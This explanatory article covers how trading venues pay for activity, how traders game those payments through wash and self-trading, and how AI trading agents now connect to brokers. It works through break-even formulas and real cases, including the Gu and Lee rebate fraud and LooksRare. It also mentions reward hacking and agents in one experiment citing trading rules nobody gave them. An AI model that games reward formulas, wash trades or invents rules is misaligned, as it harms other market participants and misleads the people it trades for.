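# Autonomous trading agents and the gaming of exchange incentive programs and market rules

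## How trading venues pay for activity, and what trading agents are

In an incentive program, a trading venue pays traders, or gives them a discount, for activity it wants. Stock, futures and crypto exchanges run such programs, as do prediction markets, and power grid operators make comparable payments to power plants. Venues pay according to a published formula, and some traders have found ways to collect the money while supplying little of what the venue wanted. Since 2026, ordinary customers have been able to hand their trading to AI agents. Whether those agents will collect the money in the same way depends first on how the payments work and which markets the agents can access.

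### The order book

Most venues bring buyers and sellers together through an order book, a running list of offers that have not yet found a counterparty. Take a contract that pays $1 if more than ten centimetres of snow fall in Chicago in January, and nothing otherwise. At some moment its book looks like this:

| Side | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | 54 cents | 200 |
| Offers to sell | 53 cents | 100 |
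| Offers to buy | 50 cents | 150 |
| Offers to buy | 49 cents | 300 |

A buyer who wants to trade immediately pays 53 cents, and a seller who wants to do the same gets 50. The 3-cent gap is the spread. Ana posts an order to buy 100 contracts at 51 cents. Nobody is selling that low, so her order waits. Then Ben sends an order to sell 100 at the best price available, and it trades against Ana's. Ana is the maker because her order was waiting on the book, and Ben is the taker because his order traded against it. Ben receives a dollar more than he would have without Ana's order, when the best price was 50 cents. If Ben had wanted to sell 300, he would have sold 100 at 51 cents, 150 at 50 and the last 50 at 49, an average of about 50.2 cents. Traders call a book liquid when it has a narrow spread and enough waiting orders for people to trade large amounts close to the current price.

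Waiting is risky for Ana. If a new forecast rules out snow, a faster trader can sell to her at 51 cents before she cancels. Makers normally earn the spread by buying a little low and selling a little high, but in a new or quiet market that may not be enough to keep them, so venues pay them extra. With a maker rebate, the venue might charge Ben 1 cent per contract, pass 0.4 cents to Ana and keep the rest. A liquidity reward pays Ana for keeping her order on the book, whether or not anybody trades against it.

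Venues also pay for volume itself, through fee discounts for heavy traders, trading contests and airdrops (distributions of new tokens to past users of a crypto platform, often in proportion to their activity). Trading fees are a large part of a venue's income, and a high volume figure is good advertising. Traders prefer venues where others already trade, so a new exchange starts with an empty order book that is hard to fill. Paying the first traders is one way to fill it.

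### What a contract finally pays

Many financial contracts end in a payment rather than the delivery of an asset, and a settlement rule, meaning a formula or procedure, sets the amount. A futures contract, for example, may settle at an average of prices over a few minutes or at the value of an index. Anyone who can move the number used in the rule can change the payout for everyone who holds the contract.

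Prediction markets trade contracts on events, like the snow contract above. A price of 51 cents means that traders collectively put the chance of the event at roughly 51%. Kalshi is a US exchange for these contracts, supervised by the federal derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Polymarket began on a blockchain, where customers trade with crypto tokens pegged to the dollar. On both, someone has to decide which outcome occurred, which is called resolution.

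A perpetual future is a bet on an asset's price with no end date. An ordinary future's price converges on the asset's price as its final day approaches. Because a perpetual has no final day, the venue uses a funding payment to keep the two prices close. When the contract trades above the asset, holders who bet on a rise pay those who bet on a fall, and when it trades below, those who bet on a fall pay. At a funding rate of 0.01%, a $10,000 position costs or earns $1 at each payment. Most traders put up only part of the position's value. A trader who puts up $2,000 for a $10,000 position has leverage of five, and a 20% move against them would wipe out the stake. The venue closes the position before that point, which is called liquidation.

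### Where a payment and its purpose part

A venue that wants a busy, liquid market cannot measure those qualities directly, so it pays for something it can count, such as trading volume. For example, an exchange might divide $10,000 a week among its traders in proportion to volume, counting each purchase and each sale as one unit per contract and charging a fee of 0.1 cents per unit. Its genuine customers generate 4 million units a week. A newcomer opens two accounts and sells a million contracts from one to the other, which adds 2 million units and costs $2,000 in fees. The newcomer receives 2 million out of 6 million shares of the pool, or $3,333, for a profit of $1,333. The genuine customers now divide $6,667 instead of $10,000, although the newcomer's trades have not improved anyone's chance to buy or sell at a good price.

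In general, if the pool is *R*, genuine volume is *H* and the fee per unit is *f*, then empty volume *x* earns a profit of *R·x/(H + x) − f·x*. The first unit is profitable if *R/H* exceeds *f*; here the reward is 0.25 cents a unit and the fee is 0.1. Each added unit dilutes the reward for the rest, so the profit peaks, with these numbers at about 2.3 million units. An exchange that raised its fee above 0.25 cents would make empty trading unprofitable, but it would also charge its genuine customers more in fees than it gave them in rewards.

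The newcomer's trades are wash trades, which leave the same person, or people acting together, with no real change of position or risk. When a single account is both buyer and seller, the trade is a self-match, which can happen by accident if two programs at one firm trade through the same account. An uneconomic trade is one that would lose money, or have no point, without the side payment it triggers. The newcomer's trades are also uneconomic, but an uneconomic trade need not be a wash trade. For example, a trader might repeatedly buy the snow contract from one stranger at 53 cents and sell it to another at 50 to qualify for a discount worth more than the losses. Those trades involve real counterparties and real risk.

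AI researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming, which means meeting a stated objective in a way its author did not intend. When the objective is a training reward or a score, they call it reward hacking. A standard example dates from 2016, when OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. The volume pool is also a stated objective that traders can meet in unintended ways. An act can be specification gaming whether or not it is lawful.

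### What a trading agent is

Computer programs have placed orders on exchanges for decades. A conventional trading algorithm follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as offering to buy one cent below the middle of the spread and to sell one cent above it, cancelling if the price jumps, and stopping at 500 contracts. If it starts trading with itself, an engineer can find the line of code that caused it.

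An autonomous trading agent is software that chooses and places orders without a person approving each one. This definition includes fixed-rule algorithms, but here the term usually means one of two newer kinds of software. The first is a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which the developer defines a numerical score and the program learns how to trade by trial and error against it. The second is a language model with access to a trading account, which follows its owner's plain-language instructions and chooses what to do each time it runs.

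Trading agents usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, originally from Anthropic, that lets AI applications use outside tools and data. Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* lists the tools that the US retail broker offered at first. With them, an agent can look up the account's buying power, fetch quotes for up to 20 stocks, simulate an order to see what warnings it triggers, and place or cancel the order. Each of these requests is a tool call. The software has no rule that links a quote to an order, so the model determines that link anew each time.

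The most detailed public record of agents trading real money comes from DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day experiment that the crypto research group DXRG ran in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how users put ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into 3,505 "vaults". They set five sliders for things like risk and trade size, and wrote a strategy for their agent in plain language. After that they could pause the agent or withdraw idle money, but only the agent could choose ordinary trades. Every few minutes the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3, received each vault's instructions and market data and had to output exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. Separate software then checked that action against hard limits, such as the maximum trade size, before any trade reached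 the market.

Tests before the launch found errors that a fixed-rule program does not make. In 57% of sell decisions, the agents cited trading rules that nobody had given them, with names like "Rule A". DXRG reduced this to 3%, largely by removing law-like wording from the prompt. With the same model and wording, a sentence stating that every trade costs 2.3% in fees appeared in 3% of the agents' reasoning when it was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, and in 74% when DXRG moved it to the first.

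DXRG found a similar effect of presentation in a second fleet, which traded perpetual futures on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid from June to August. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report that the agents saw a list of the day's three biggest gainers. They picked assets just inside the cut-off about 1.75 times as often as assets just outside it, although the two groups' market states were statistically identical. A notice about a trading reward in the same feed would presumably influence such agents too, so an incentive program might affect an agent whose owner never mentioned one. This is a guess based on how the agents treated fees and rankings.

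Neither fleet traded well. In DX Terminal Pro, the median vault finished with 0.492 times its starting money, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Owners together still withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so the losses must have been very uneven. In the second fleet, 15% of the agents active in one August week were ahead, compared with 53% of a matched sample of retail accounts. Most of that fleet traded simulated $10,000 accounts at live prices, without funding payments or the worse prices that real orders often get, so real accounts would probably have done worse. These unflattering figures are DXRG's own measurements of systems it built and ran.

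### Where agents can trade

Crypto venues were the first to open to AI trading agents. In April 2026 the US crypto exchange Gemini (unrelated to Google's Gemini model) began letting customers connect models such as ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts. *Gemini Launches AI-Driven Agentic Trading on Crypto Exchange*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, classes the launch as a hazard because nobody had reported harm.

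Robinhood followed on 27 May, announcing that customers could connect outside agents to a separate account that holds only the money they move there (Robinhood, 2026). It said orders might go through without the customer's input on each one. The trial version covered only stocks. SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026) called Robinhood the first major US retail brokerage to give agents access to securities trading. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for the agent's trades.

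Other brokers have been more cautious. When Interactive Brokers (2026) announced a connection to Claude on 1 June, clients had to approve every trade. By 22 October, connected models could submit orders without approval for each trade, according to *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026). The broker confines this trading to an "AI Partition" with its own cash, according to its product page, *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. The agent can trade eligible stocks and stock options there, but it cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks, and the broker slows its orders. Charles Schwab has gone less far. Its pilot began with one AI model, which cannot move client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

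Connecting an outside agent takes some technical skill, but the agents Robinhood announced in late September are built into its own app and don't require it. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers and noted that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect their own agents. Robinhood (2026) described the feature more cautiously, as coming soon to eligible US customers. The app asks customers to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. An agent that needs this approval is not autonomous in the sense used here.

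By the end of September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents, and Robinhood said its tools were used almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. A tool call can be just a request for a price, so the total does not show how many calls led to an order, although Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. The amount of money in the accounts is a better guide to scale. On the company's October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that customers held more than $250 million in agent accounts, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform, and about $1,700 per account if the number of accounts had not grown since September.

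Counts for crypto are less reliable. Yellow's *17,000 AI Agents Hit DeFi Since 2025* reports 17,000 agents in decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run on blockchains without a broker, but adds that most of them work as analysts or assistants while people set the goals. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains (2026)*, a study of DeFi investment agents, points out that the public ledger records what an agent did but not who or what triggered it. A person may therefore be controlling a wallet labelled as an agent.

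The products that agents may trade matter at least as much as the number of agents. A customer's agent that can only buy and resell stocks can earn few incentive payments, because stock exchanges pay their rebates to member firms and many retail brokers do not pass them on. Crypto exchanges and prediction markets often pay customers directly. Robinhood said in May that it would extend agent access to crypto, futures and event contracts. By October it was offering perpetual futures to US customers and running its own prediction-market exchange, Rothera.

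## Rewards paid for each trade

A venue that pays for each trade has to ensure that trading with oneself costs more than it earns. On most exchanges it does, because the taker's fee funds the maker's rebate.

### When self-trading pays

Suppose a trader sells *n* contracts from one account to another and then sells them back. On each of the two trades, one account is the maker and receives a rebate of *r* per contract, while the other is the taker and pays a fee of *t*. There is also some chance *p* that a stranger trades against one of the orders first. That leaves the trader with an unwanted position, which costs *L* on average to get rid of. The round trip makes money if the reward, less the fees and the expected price loss, is above zero:

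*2nr − 2nt − pL > 0*

Trading with oneself normally loses money because the taker fee exceeds the maker rebate. If a venue charges takers 1 cent per contract and pays makers 0.4 cents, a round trip of 100 contracts loses $1.20 even if no outside trader fills any of the orders, and the loss grows with the size of the trade.

But *r* and *t* are the amounts that reach the trader, and these can differ from the exchange's price list. A broker may cover the taker's fee, or the venue may waive it during a promotion. A crypto platform may pay in tokens that sell for more than the fee. Coincub's *Detecting Wash Trading on DEXs* describes how traders can also recover fees on decentralised exchanges, where customers trade against a pool of tokens that other users supply in return for the fees. Someone who supplies most of a pool and then trades against it pays most of the fee to themselves.

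Self-traders can reduce the last term by choosing contracts that nobody else wants to trade. A rebate meant to attract orders is therefore safest to collect in markets where no other traders would benefit from those orders.

### Gu and Lee

In February 2021, Suyun Gu, a Miami man who resold nutritional supplements online, found a case where the condition held. Social-media users were driving up the prices of "meme stocks" such as GameStop and AMC, and a US House committee held a hearing about it. Robinhood's Vlad Tenev testified that his firm had pioneered options trading with no commission or contract fee. Gu, who had once developed trading systems for financial firms, watched at least part of the hearing and concluded that Robinhood's customers never paid the taker's fee. He opened an account the next day and called his friend Yong Lee, who opened one too.

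The US securities regulator, the SEC (2021), described the scheme in its complaint. It identified the brokers only by letter, but Baker and Robinson (2021), in *SEC uncovers alleged $1 million meme stock fraud scheme*, named Robinhood as one of them. Gu and Lee needed two kinds of account:

- A broker in Greenwich, Connecticut, passed the exchanges' rebates and fees on to its customers. Gu and Lee placed their maker orders there and switched on a feature that sent each order to the exchange with the highest rebate.
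- Robinhood sent its customers' orders to wholesale market makers, which are trading firms that either fill an order themselves or forward it to an exchange. When a wholesaler forwarded an order, it paid the taker's fee, and the customer paid nothing. Gu and Lee placed their taker orders there.

They traded put options. A put is the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a certain date. Gu picked puts with strikes far below the share price, on stocks the public was eager to buy, because he expected nobody else to trade those puts. He also hoped the wholesalers would not want them and would forward his orders to the exchange where his other order was waiting.

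On 4 March Gu traded puts on Rocket Companies with a strike price of $5. The shares closed that day at $26.86, so they would have had to fall by more than 80% before the puts were worth exercising. At 13:07:54 he offered to sell 500 of the puts from the Greenwich account. Eight seconds later he sent an order through Robinhood to buy 500, which traded against his own offer and earned him $215 in rebates. He then reversed the trade, using the Greenwich account to post an order to buy 500 and selling first 100 and then 400 to it through Robinhood, for another $215. After 35 seconds his positions were the same as at the start, and he had earned $430 in rebates.

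The exchange charged takers 50 cents per contract and paid makers up to 53 cents, adding the extra 3 cents itself to attract orders. The Greenwich broker kept 10 cents of the rebate. Each contract therefore moved money as follows:

| Party | Gain or loss per contract |
|---|---|
| Wholesale market maker | −50 cents |
| Exchange | −3 cents |
| Greenwich broker | +10 cents |
| Gu, before commissions | +43 cents |

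If Gu had paid the taker's fee himself, he would have lost 7 cents a contract and had no reason to start. The profit came from holding both accounts at once, and neither broker's pricing was a mistake on its own.

Commissions and other fees took a large part of it, as the totals in the complaint show:

| | Gu | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Wash trades | about 11,430 | about 2,360 |
| Contracts | 2.9 million | 405,000 |
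| Rebates received | $1,370,000 | $174,000 |
| Net gain | $668,671 | $51,334 |
| Net gain per trade | $58.50 | $21.75 |
| Net gain per contract | 23 cents | 13 cents |

Lee paid about 70% of his rebates in commissions and fees, and Gu paid about half. Gu did better partly because he traded in larger blocks and partly because some of his later trades earned 80 to 85 cents a contract. Another 13 cents in commission would have wiped out Lee's margin.

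Both brokers froze the accounts on 4 March, two weeks after Gu began. Lee stopped, but Gu continued until mid-April with new brokers and with accounts belonging to a relative and friends, and he misled the brokers who questioned him. He truthfully told one that he aimed to open and close trades at the same price and profit from the rebates, but he left out that he was on both sides of the trades. Under oath, he said that exchanges pay rebates "to promote liquidity" and admitted that he had intended to trade against himself.

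The SEC charged both men with fraud under the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The SEC (2021) also alleged that the scheme had distorted volume in the options and drawn other traders into them. Lee settled without admitting or denying the allegations. He agreed to give up his $51,334, plus $515 in interest, and to pay a $25,000 penalty.

Gu contested the case, but in September 2024 a federal court in New Jersey ruled against him without a trial, according to the SEC's *Suyun Gu, et al* (2025). The court found that he had gone to great lengths to hide the scheme and had continued even after Lee sent him an article defining wash trading. In its final judgment in July 2025, the court ordered him to give up $621,703, plus $134,663 in interest, and to pay a penalty of $621,703. The total, about $1.38 million, is roughly what he had collected in rebates before costs.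 Only the two traders were defendants, so the judgments did not require the brokers or the exchange to change their prices.

### Fee discounts for volume

Most large crypto exchanges charge lower fees to customers who trade more. Binance, the largest, assigns customers VIP levels based on their trading volume over the past 30 days and their holdings of its own token, BNB. A higher level is worth more to customers who do more real trading. A newcomer who does no other trading gains nothing from a discount, so mostly real and fairly large customers have a reason to inflate their volume.

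Under the fee schedule that Binance (2022) published in July 2022, a customer at level 3, with $20 million of monthly volume, paid 0.1% as a taker. Level 4 required $100 million and lowered the taker fee to 0.04%. If all of the customer's genuine trades were taker trades, moving up would save $12,000 a month. The customer could make up the missing $80 million by trading with a second account, but this would cost more than it saved. At the usual 0.07% maker fee, the first account alone would pay $56,000, and the second account would pay fees as well.

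On 8 July 2022 Binance stopped charging fees on 13 bitcoin trading pairs, and at first it still counted those trades towards VIP levels. The cost of trading the missing $80 million fell from at least $56,000 to almost nothing. Customers still had to hold enough BNB (500 for level 4), however much they traded. They did not need a second account, because they could buy from one stranger and sell to another at almost no loss. The difference between buying and selling prices in the main bitcoin pairs is tiny.

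Volume jumped, and the data company Kaiko counted the equivalent of $11.3 billion in bitcoin trading in one day, the second-highest daily figure it had recorded in dollars. Kaiko concluded that much of it was probably wash trading to reach VIP levels, citing a sharp rise in the average trade size from the day the fees ended. But free trading would also attract some large genuine orders, and trade sizes can't distinguish those from wash trades. Changpeng Zhao, then Binance's chief executive, also blamed customers who were gaming the VIP system, according to PYMNTS's *Binance CEO, Lightning Rod for Controversy, Launches Bitcoin Price War*. His explanation is stronger evidence than the outside data because he could presumably see which accounts were trading.

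Binance soon stopped counting trades in the 13 pairs toward VIP levels. This also hurt honest customers who traded bitcoin. From 26 July, Binance lowered the volume requirements for levels 4 to 9. Kaiko reported that Binance ended free trading on most of the pairs nine months after the promotion began.

*Exchange market share, market makers, and murky behavior* (Galati, 2024) used the fee change as a natural experiment and found that market makers widened their spreads and offered smaller quantities of bitcoin. Customers' total trading costs rose despite the extra volume and the absence of fees, but Binance gained market share.

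Binance's later programs close the same gap in advance. When Binance offered free trading in pairs with FDUSD, a token pegged to the dollar, it excluded those trades from the volume counted toward VIP levels 2 to 9 and from its rebates for liquidity providers. The 2024 rules of its options program exclude self-trades (Binance, 2024). Traders can still reach VIP levels through volume, and in March 2026 Binance lowered the monthly futures volume for the first level from $15 million to $5 million, which makes that level easier to reach by any kind of trading. It also expanded a route to VIP status through assets held, where wash trades do not help.

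### Tokens for trading

A platform that pays in its own token can offer rewards far larger than its income, at least while the token keeps its price. FCoin, a crypto exchange that opened in 2018, was an early large example. Under a scheme called trade mining, it refunded customers' trading fees in a token called FT and paid 80% of its fee income to FT holders. In the break-even condition, the refund made *r* equal to *t*, so a self-trader lost only the spread and profited if FT rose or if the income from holding it was large enough. But much of that income came from fees paid by other people who were trading to collect FT. FCoin briefly reported more volume than any established exchange. It shut down in February 2020, when its founder, Zhang Jian, said it could not repay between 7,000 and 13,000 bitcoin.

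LooksRare's program is much better documented because its trades are on a public blockchain. LooksRare is a marketplace for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique blockchain entries that usually represent ownership of a digital picture. It opened on 10 January 2022 to compete with OpenSea, the dominant marketplace. Each day it divided a fixed number of its LOOKS tokens among buyers and sellers in proportion to their trading volume. The daily pool shrank in four steps. According to the wallet company imToken, it started at 2,866,500 LOOKS a day for 30 days and then fell to 1,361,587.5 for the next 90.

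*Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward rule and the platform's fee, 2% of each sale. Daily volume averaged about $550 million in the first 30 days, according to NFTgators. A trader who produced $10 million of that by selling the same picture back and forth between two wallets would pay $200,000 in fees and receive 10/550 of the daily pool of 2,866,500 LOOKS, or about 52,100 LOOKS. At $5 each, these would be worth about $260,600, for a profit of roughly $60,600 before network charges. At $3.84 each, the trader would break even.

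New traders have a reason to join as long as trading is profitable, so volume should grow until total fees equal the value of the pool. If the pool is worth *R* a day and the fee rate is *f*, daily volume settles near *R/f*. At a 2% fee, each dollar of reward supports $50 of trading.

LooksRare came close to that on at least one day. On day 79 traders paid about $3.4 million in fees and received LOOKS worth about $3.4 million, as Fortune (2022) reported. The equation also fits the drop in activity after the first phase:

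| Period | LOOKS per day | Daily volume | Daily fees at 2% | LOOKS price at which traders break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 2,866,500 | about $550 million | $11 million | $3.84 |
| Weeks after 9 February | 1,361,587.5 | about $150 million | $3 million | $2.20 |
| Day 79 | 1,361,587.5 | about $170 million | $3.4 million | $2.50 |

The pool fell by just over half and volume fell by almost three quarters. LOOKS lost value at the same time, so the equation accounts for the larger fall in volume.

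Traders who staked LOOKS, meaning that they locked the tokens up with the platform, also got back some of the fee, because LooksRare paid its fee income to stakers (altFINS, *LooksRare LOOKS research report UPDATE 6.2.2022*, 2022). A self-trader who owned a tenth of the staked tokens would recover a tenth of every fee and so pay a net 1.8% instead of 2%. If self-traders staked enough, volume could settle above *R/f*.

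The profit from selling an NFT to oneself could be small. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) describes a picture from the Bored Ape Yacht Club collection that sold on LooksRare for 91 ether. Buyer and seller each received about $3,500 in LOOKS. The fee was 1.82 ether, or about $5,800 if ether cost $3,200, so one person acting as both buyer and seller would have gained about $1,200. LooksRare also collected royalties for an NFT's creators, and a 1% royalty would have cost another $2,900, so self-traders had good reason to prefer collections without royalties. Meebits, a royalty-free collection of 20,000 blocky cartoon figures, had more wash trading than any other collection when such trading peaked on 11 January, one day after LooksRare opened.

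Cho, Serneels and Matteson (2022), in *Non-fungible token transactions*, followed one Meebit that changed hands 32 times on 17 January between the same two wallets. They found many other Meebits traded back and forth between pairs of wallets. A large number of suspected wash trades at very high prices pushed the collection's average recorded price to about $342,000, three times that of the much better-known CryptoPunks, although the cheapest Meebits typically cost only 2 or 3 ether. Inflated prices suited the self-traders because they produced more volume per trade and kept strangers from buying the token between trades, so the expected price loss was close to zero. Cho and colleagues inferred that much of the wash trading involved little automation, because the same pairs of wallets were used repeatedly when software could easily have created a new wallet for every trade.

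### How much of the volume was empty

By April 2022, about $18 billion of LooksRare's volume, or 95% of the total, had come from wash sales, according to figures from the tracking firm CryptoSlam that Fortune published. Niu and colleagues reached 94.5% using a method that looks for NFTs circulating within small groups of wallets. Wallets are anonymous, so neither figure is exact, but an error large enough to change the conclusion that most of the volume was wash trading is unlikely. The flagged trades made up only 22% of LooksRare's transactions, but they work out to an average of 112 ether each, compared with 1.8 ether for the others.

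Wash trading's share of volume fell as LooksRare cut the rewards. It peaked at 98.2% in January 2022, stayed above 92% until April and was down to 69.5% a year after the launch. The amount of wash trading probably fell much more than its share did. At a total of $550 million a day, a share of 98.2% leaves about $10 million of genuine trade. If genuine trade had stayed at $10 million, a share of 69.5% would mean a total of $33 million a day, 94% less than at the start.

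Niu and colleagues also compared LooksRare with three other marketplaces. X2Y2, which paid trading rewards too, had a wash share of 84.2%. Its fee was 0.5%, so each dollar of reward could support $200 of trading, four times as much as on LooksRare. The study puts the share at 29.9% on Blur and 25.1% on OpenSea and classes both as markets without rewards, but Blur gave tokens to its users in 2023, so it is a poor example of one. The study's OpenSea volume is 37 billion ether, roughly 300 times all the ether in existence, so there is an error in the data or the units. The changes within LooksRare are better evidence that rewards caused the wash trading, because the marketplace and the method stayed the same while the reward fell. But the whole NFT market was also shrinking over those months.

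Cho and colleagues report that, besides the scheduled cuts, LooksRare raised its transaction fees and limited the LOOKS it paid out each day, but they still found many traders exploiting the system. Both measures directly affect the break-even condition. NFTgators reported that LooksRare later gave 95% of the trading rewards to sellers and 5% to buyers, and a quarter of its fee income to the creators and owners of collections. The new reward split may have helped honest sellers, but self-traders still collect the full 100% because they are both seller and buyer. Sharing the fee income mattered slightly more, because it reduced the part of the fee that self-traders could recover by staking.

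### Points programs

Since LooksRare, many crypto exchanges have replaced the daily token payment with points. Customers earn points for trading and other activity, and the exchange later converts the points into tokens in an airdrop. Hyperliquid did this in November 2024, and its tokens were worth more than $1 billion on the first day. Competing exchanges ran their own points programs in 2025.

Points change the calculation because traders don't know what they will be worth when they earn them. Suppose that $1 million of self-trading costs $500 in fees and earns 100 points. The trader profits only if each point eventually brings in more than $5. The exchange can also cancel points it considers undeserved before it distributes any tokens. According to Coincub, traders send assets back and forth between their own wallets when they expect the tokens to be worth more than the costs. On an exchange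 that charges no fees, such as Lighter for its ordinary accounts in 2025, almost any point value above zero makes self-trading profitable, so the exchange depends entirely on its ability to tell genuine trades from empty ones.

Outsiders find it hard to check whether traders are trading with themselves to earn rewards. In October 2025 the data site DefiLlama removed the perpetual-futures volume of Aster, an exchange with a points program, because it tracked Binance's almost exactly. An independent group of customers would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but it does not prove self-trading, and DefiLlama later restored the figures. Some traders wash trade before a rewards program exists. Researchers at Columbia University have attributed about a quarter of Polymarket's past volume to wash trading, at a time when many users were hoping for a token that Polymarket had not yet announced.

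Binance's Alpha Points, which started in April 2025, used a formula that gave few extra points for large volumes. A customer who bought $2 of eligible tokens in a day earned one point, and each doubling of the amount added one more. Purchases of $1,024 earned 10 points, and ten times as much earned only 13. Customers with enough points could claim airdrops. In May, Binance began deducting points for each claim, so customers had to keep earning them.

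This formula gives traders little reason to inflate volume on one account but a strong reason to open many. Ten accounts that each buy $1,024 of tokens earn 100 points in total, while one account that buys the same $10,240 of tokens earns 13. Identity checks therefore matter more than the fee. A person with ten accounts would also have to make small purchases on each every day, which is tedious by hand but easy for software.

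## Rewards paid for keeping orders on the book

If a venue pays traders for keeping orders on the book, whether or not those orders are filled, traders lose the usual reason to trade with themselves, because extra trades don't increase the reward. But the venue needs a way to compare orders, since an order close to the current price helps customers more than one far from it.

### How Polymarket scores an order

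Polymarket sets aside a pool of money for each market it wants to encourage and divides it every day among the makers. The formula in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* gives each contract in an order a score of

*S = ((v − s)/v)² · b*

- *s* is the distance in cents between the order's price and the midpoint, which lies halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. Polymarket adjusts the midpoint for a minimum order size, presumably so that nobody can shift it with a tiny order.
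- *v* is the distance at which an order stops counting.
- *b* is a multiplier for orders during a game.

Every Polymarket question has a Yes contract and a No contract. An order to buy Yes at 49 cents amounts to an order to sell No at 51, because exactly one of the two will pay $1. Polymarket therefore adds up a trader's scores for buying Yes and selling No (*Q₁*), and separately those for selling Yes and buying No (*Q₂*). If the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, the trader's combined score is

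*Q = max( min(Q₁, Q₂), max(Q₁, Q₂)/c )*

The scaling factor *c* was 3 on all markets in the version of Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* that set out the April 2026 rewards, so a trader with orders on only one side gets a third of that side's score. If the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90 cents, the trader's score is the smaller of the two sides' scores, *Q₁* and *Q₂*, so one-sided orders earn nothing.

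Suppose the midpoint is 50 cents, *v* is 3 cents and *b* is 1. Ana and Ben each post two orders for Yes contracts:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Order to buy | 100 at 49 cents | 100 at 48 cents |
| Order to sell | 100 at 51 cents | 100 at 52 cents |
| Distance from midpoint (*s*) | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Score per contract (*S*) | (2/3)² = 0.444 | (1/3)² = 0.111 |
| *Q₁* and *Q₂* | 44.4 each | 11.1 each |
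| Combined score (*Q*) | 44.4 | 11.1 |

Ben would need 400 contracts on each side to match Ana. If Ana cancelled her order to sell, her score would fall to 14.8.

Polymarket samples the book once a minute at a random moment, up to 1,440 times a day. In each sample, it divides each maker's score by the total for all makers, which gives Ana 80% and Ben 20%. It then adds up these shares over the day and divides the pool in proportion to the sums. If nothing changed all day and the pool was $100, Ana would receive $80. In April 2026, Polymarket offered more than $5 million in rewards for sports and esports, including $10,000 for each English Premier League match.

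### Orders that score without trading

The formula does not depend on whether an order trades, and Ana often does best if nobody takes hers. Suppose she is the only maker in a market with a $100 daily pool, and she loses $5 each time a better-informed trader takes one of her orders. Twenty such losses in a day would cancel out her reward. If nobody trades, she keeps the full $100, and the venue has paid for orders that no customer used.

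Polymarket's formula limits this partly by squaring the distance, which draws makers towards the midpoint, where their orders are most likely to trade. The stricter rule for extreme prices matters because the formula counts contracts rather than dollars. An order to buy 1,000 contracts at 1 cent risks only $10, so a trader could post a huge one cheaply. Under that rule, the trader must also offer to sell in order to score, and selling at 3 cents risks 97 cents per contract.

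The random timing also reduces the reward for orders posted only briefly. The crypto exchange Gemini runs a similar program for its prediction markets but records the book at a fixed moment in each minute, according to Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program* (2026). Under that rule, an order that stays on the book for one second could score as much as one that stays for the whole minute. With random timing, the one-second order would appear in only one sample in 60 on average. Gemini relies instead on its right to withhold rewards for "quoting without a bona fide intent to trade", which requires a judgment about what the trader intended.

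Gemini's formula is safer in markets with few makers. Gemini splits the pool equally among the minutes of the day and keeps the share for any minute in which nobody qualified. Polymarket divides the whole pool among the makers who scored, so a lone maker present for ten minutes would receive all of it.

Makers respond to these details. In a master's thesis, Parshant (2025) found that makers on Polymarket's order book keep adjusting their prices to earn as much reward as possible while limiting the positions they build up. *polymarket-sports-mm*, a trading program anyone can download from PyPI, quotes on both sides of sports markets to maximise the squared score. Neither practice is an abuse in itself, since Polymarket wrote the formula to attract close, two-sided orders.

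A venue can exclude makers who never trade by requiring some volume. The perpetual futures version of Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, which pays makers $75,000 a day, admits only those with at least 1% of maker volume over the past seven days. More volume raises the score slowly, so a maker with 25% of the volume scores about 1.7 times as much as one with 1% and the same orders. The threshold gives a maker just below it a reason to trade with itself, so Polymarket ignores trades between accounts that it knows are linked.

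### A flat fee for staying in the market

Some venues pay a market maker a fixed sum for meeting a set standard. In an example from a Kalshi (2026) blog post, Kalshi pays an invented firm, Bank Street Trading, $100,000 a month to keep an order to buy and an order to sell on the book for at least 95% of every hour. Each order must be for at least $5,000, and their prices must be no more than 0.1% apart. If ether costs $2,000, orders to buy at $1,999 and sell at $2,001 would be close enough.

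Bank Street earns nothing extra for larger orders or a narrower gap between its buy and sell prices, so it has little reason to exceed the minimum. It may also be absent for three minutes of every hour. Its best time to leave is when news is moving the price, which is also when customers most need someone to trade with.

For the rest of the hour, the firm has to keep quoting, even to faster traders. Suppose ether rises to $2,001.40 on larger exchanges before Bank Street can update its orders. A fast trader buys from Bank Street at $2,001 and gains 40 cents per ether, or $1.10 on a $5,500 trade, and the firm loses the same amount. If this kept happening, a maker without a subsidy would widen its quotes or leave, but Bank Street can lose almost $100,000 a month and still make a profit.

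### The ether trades on Kalshi

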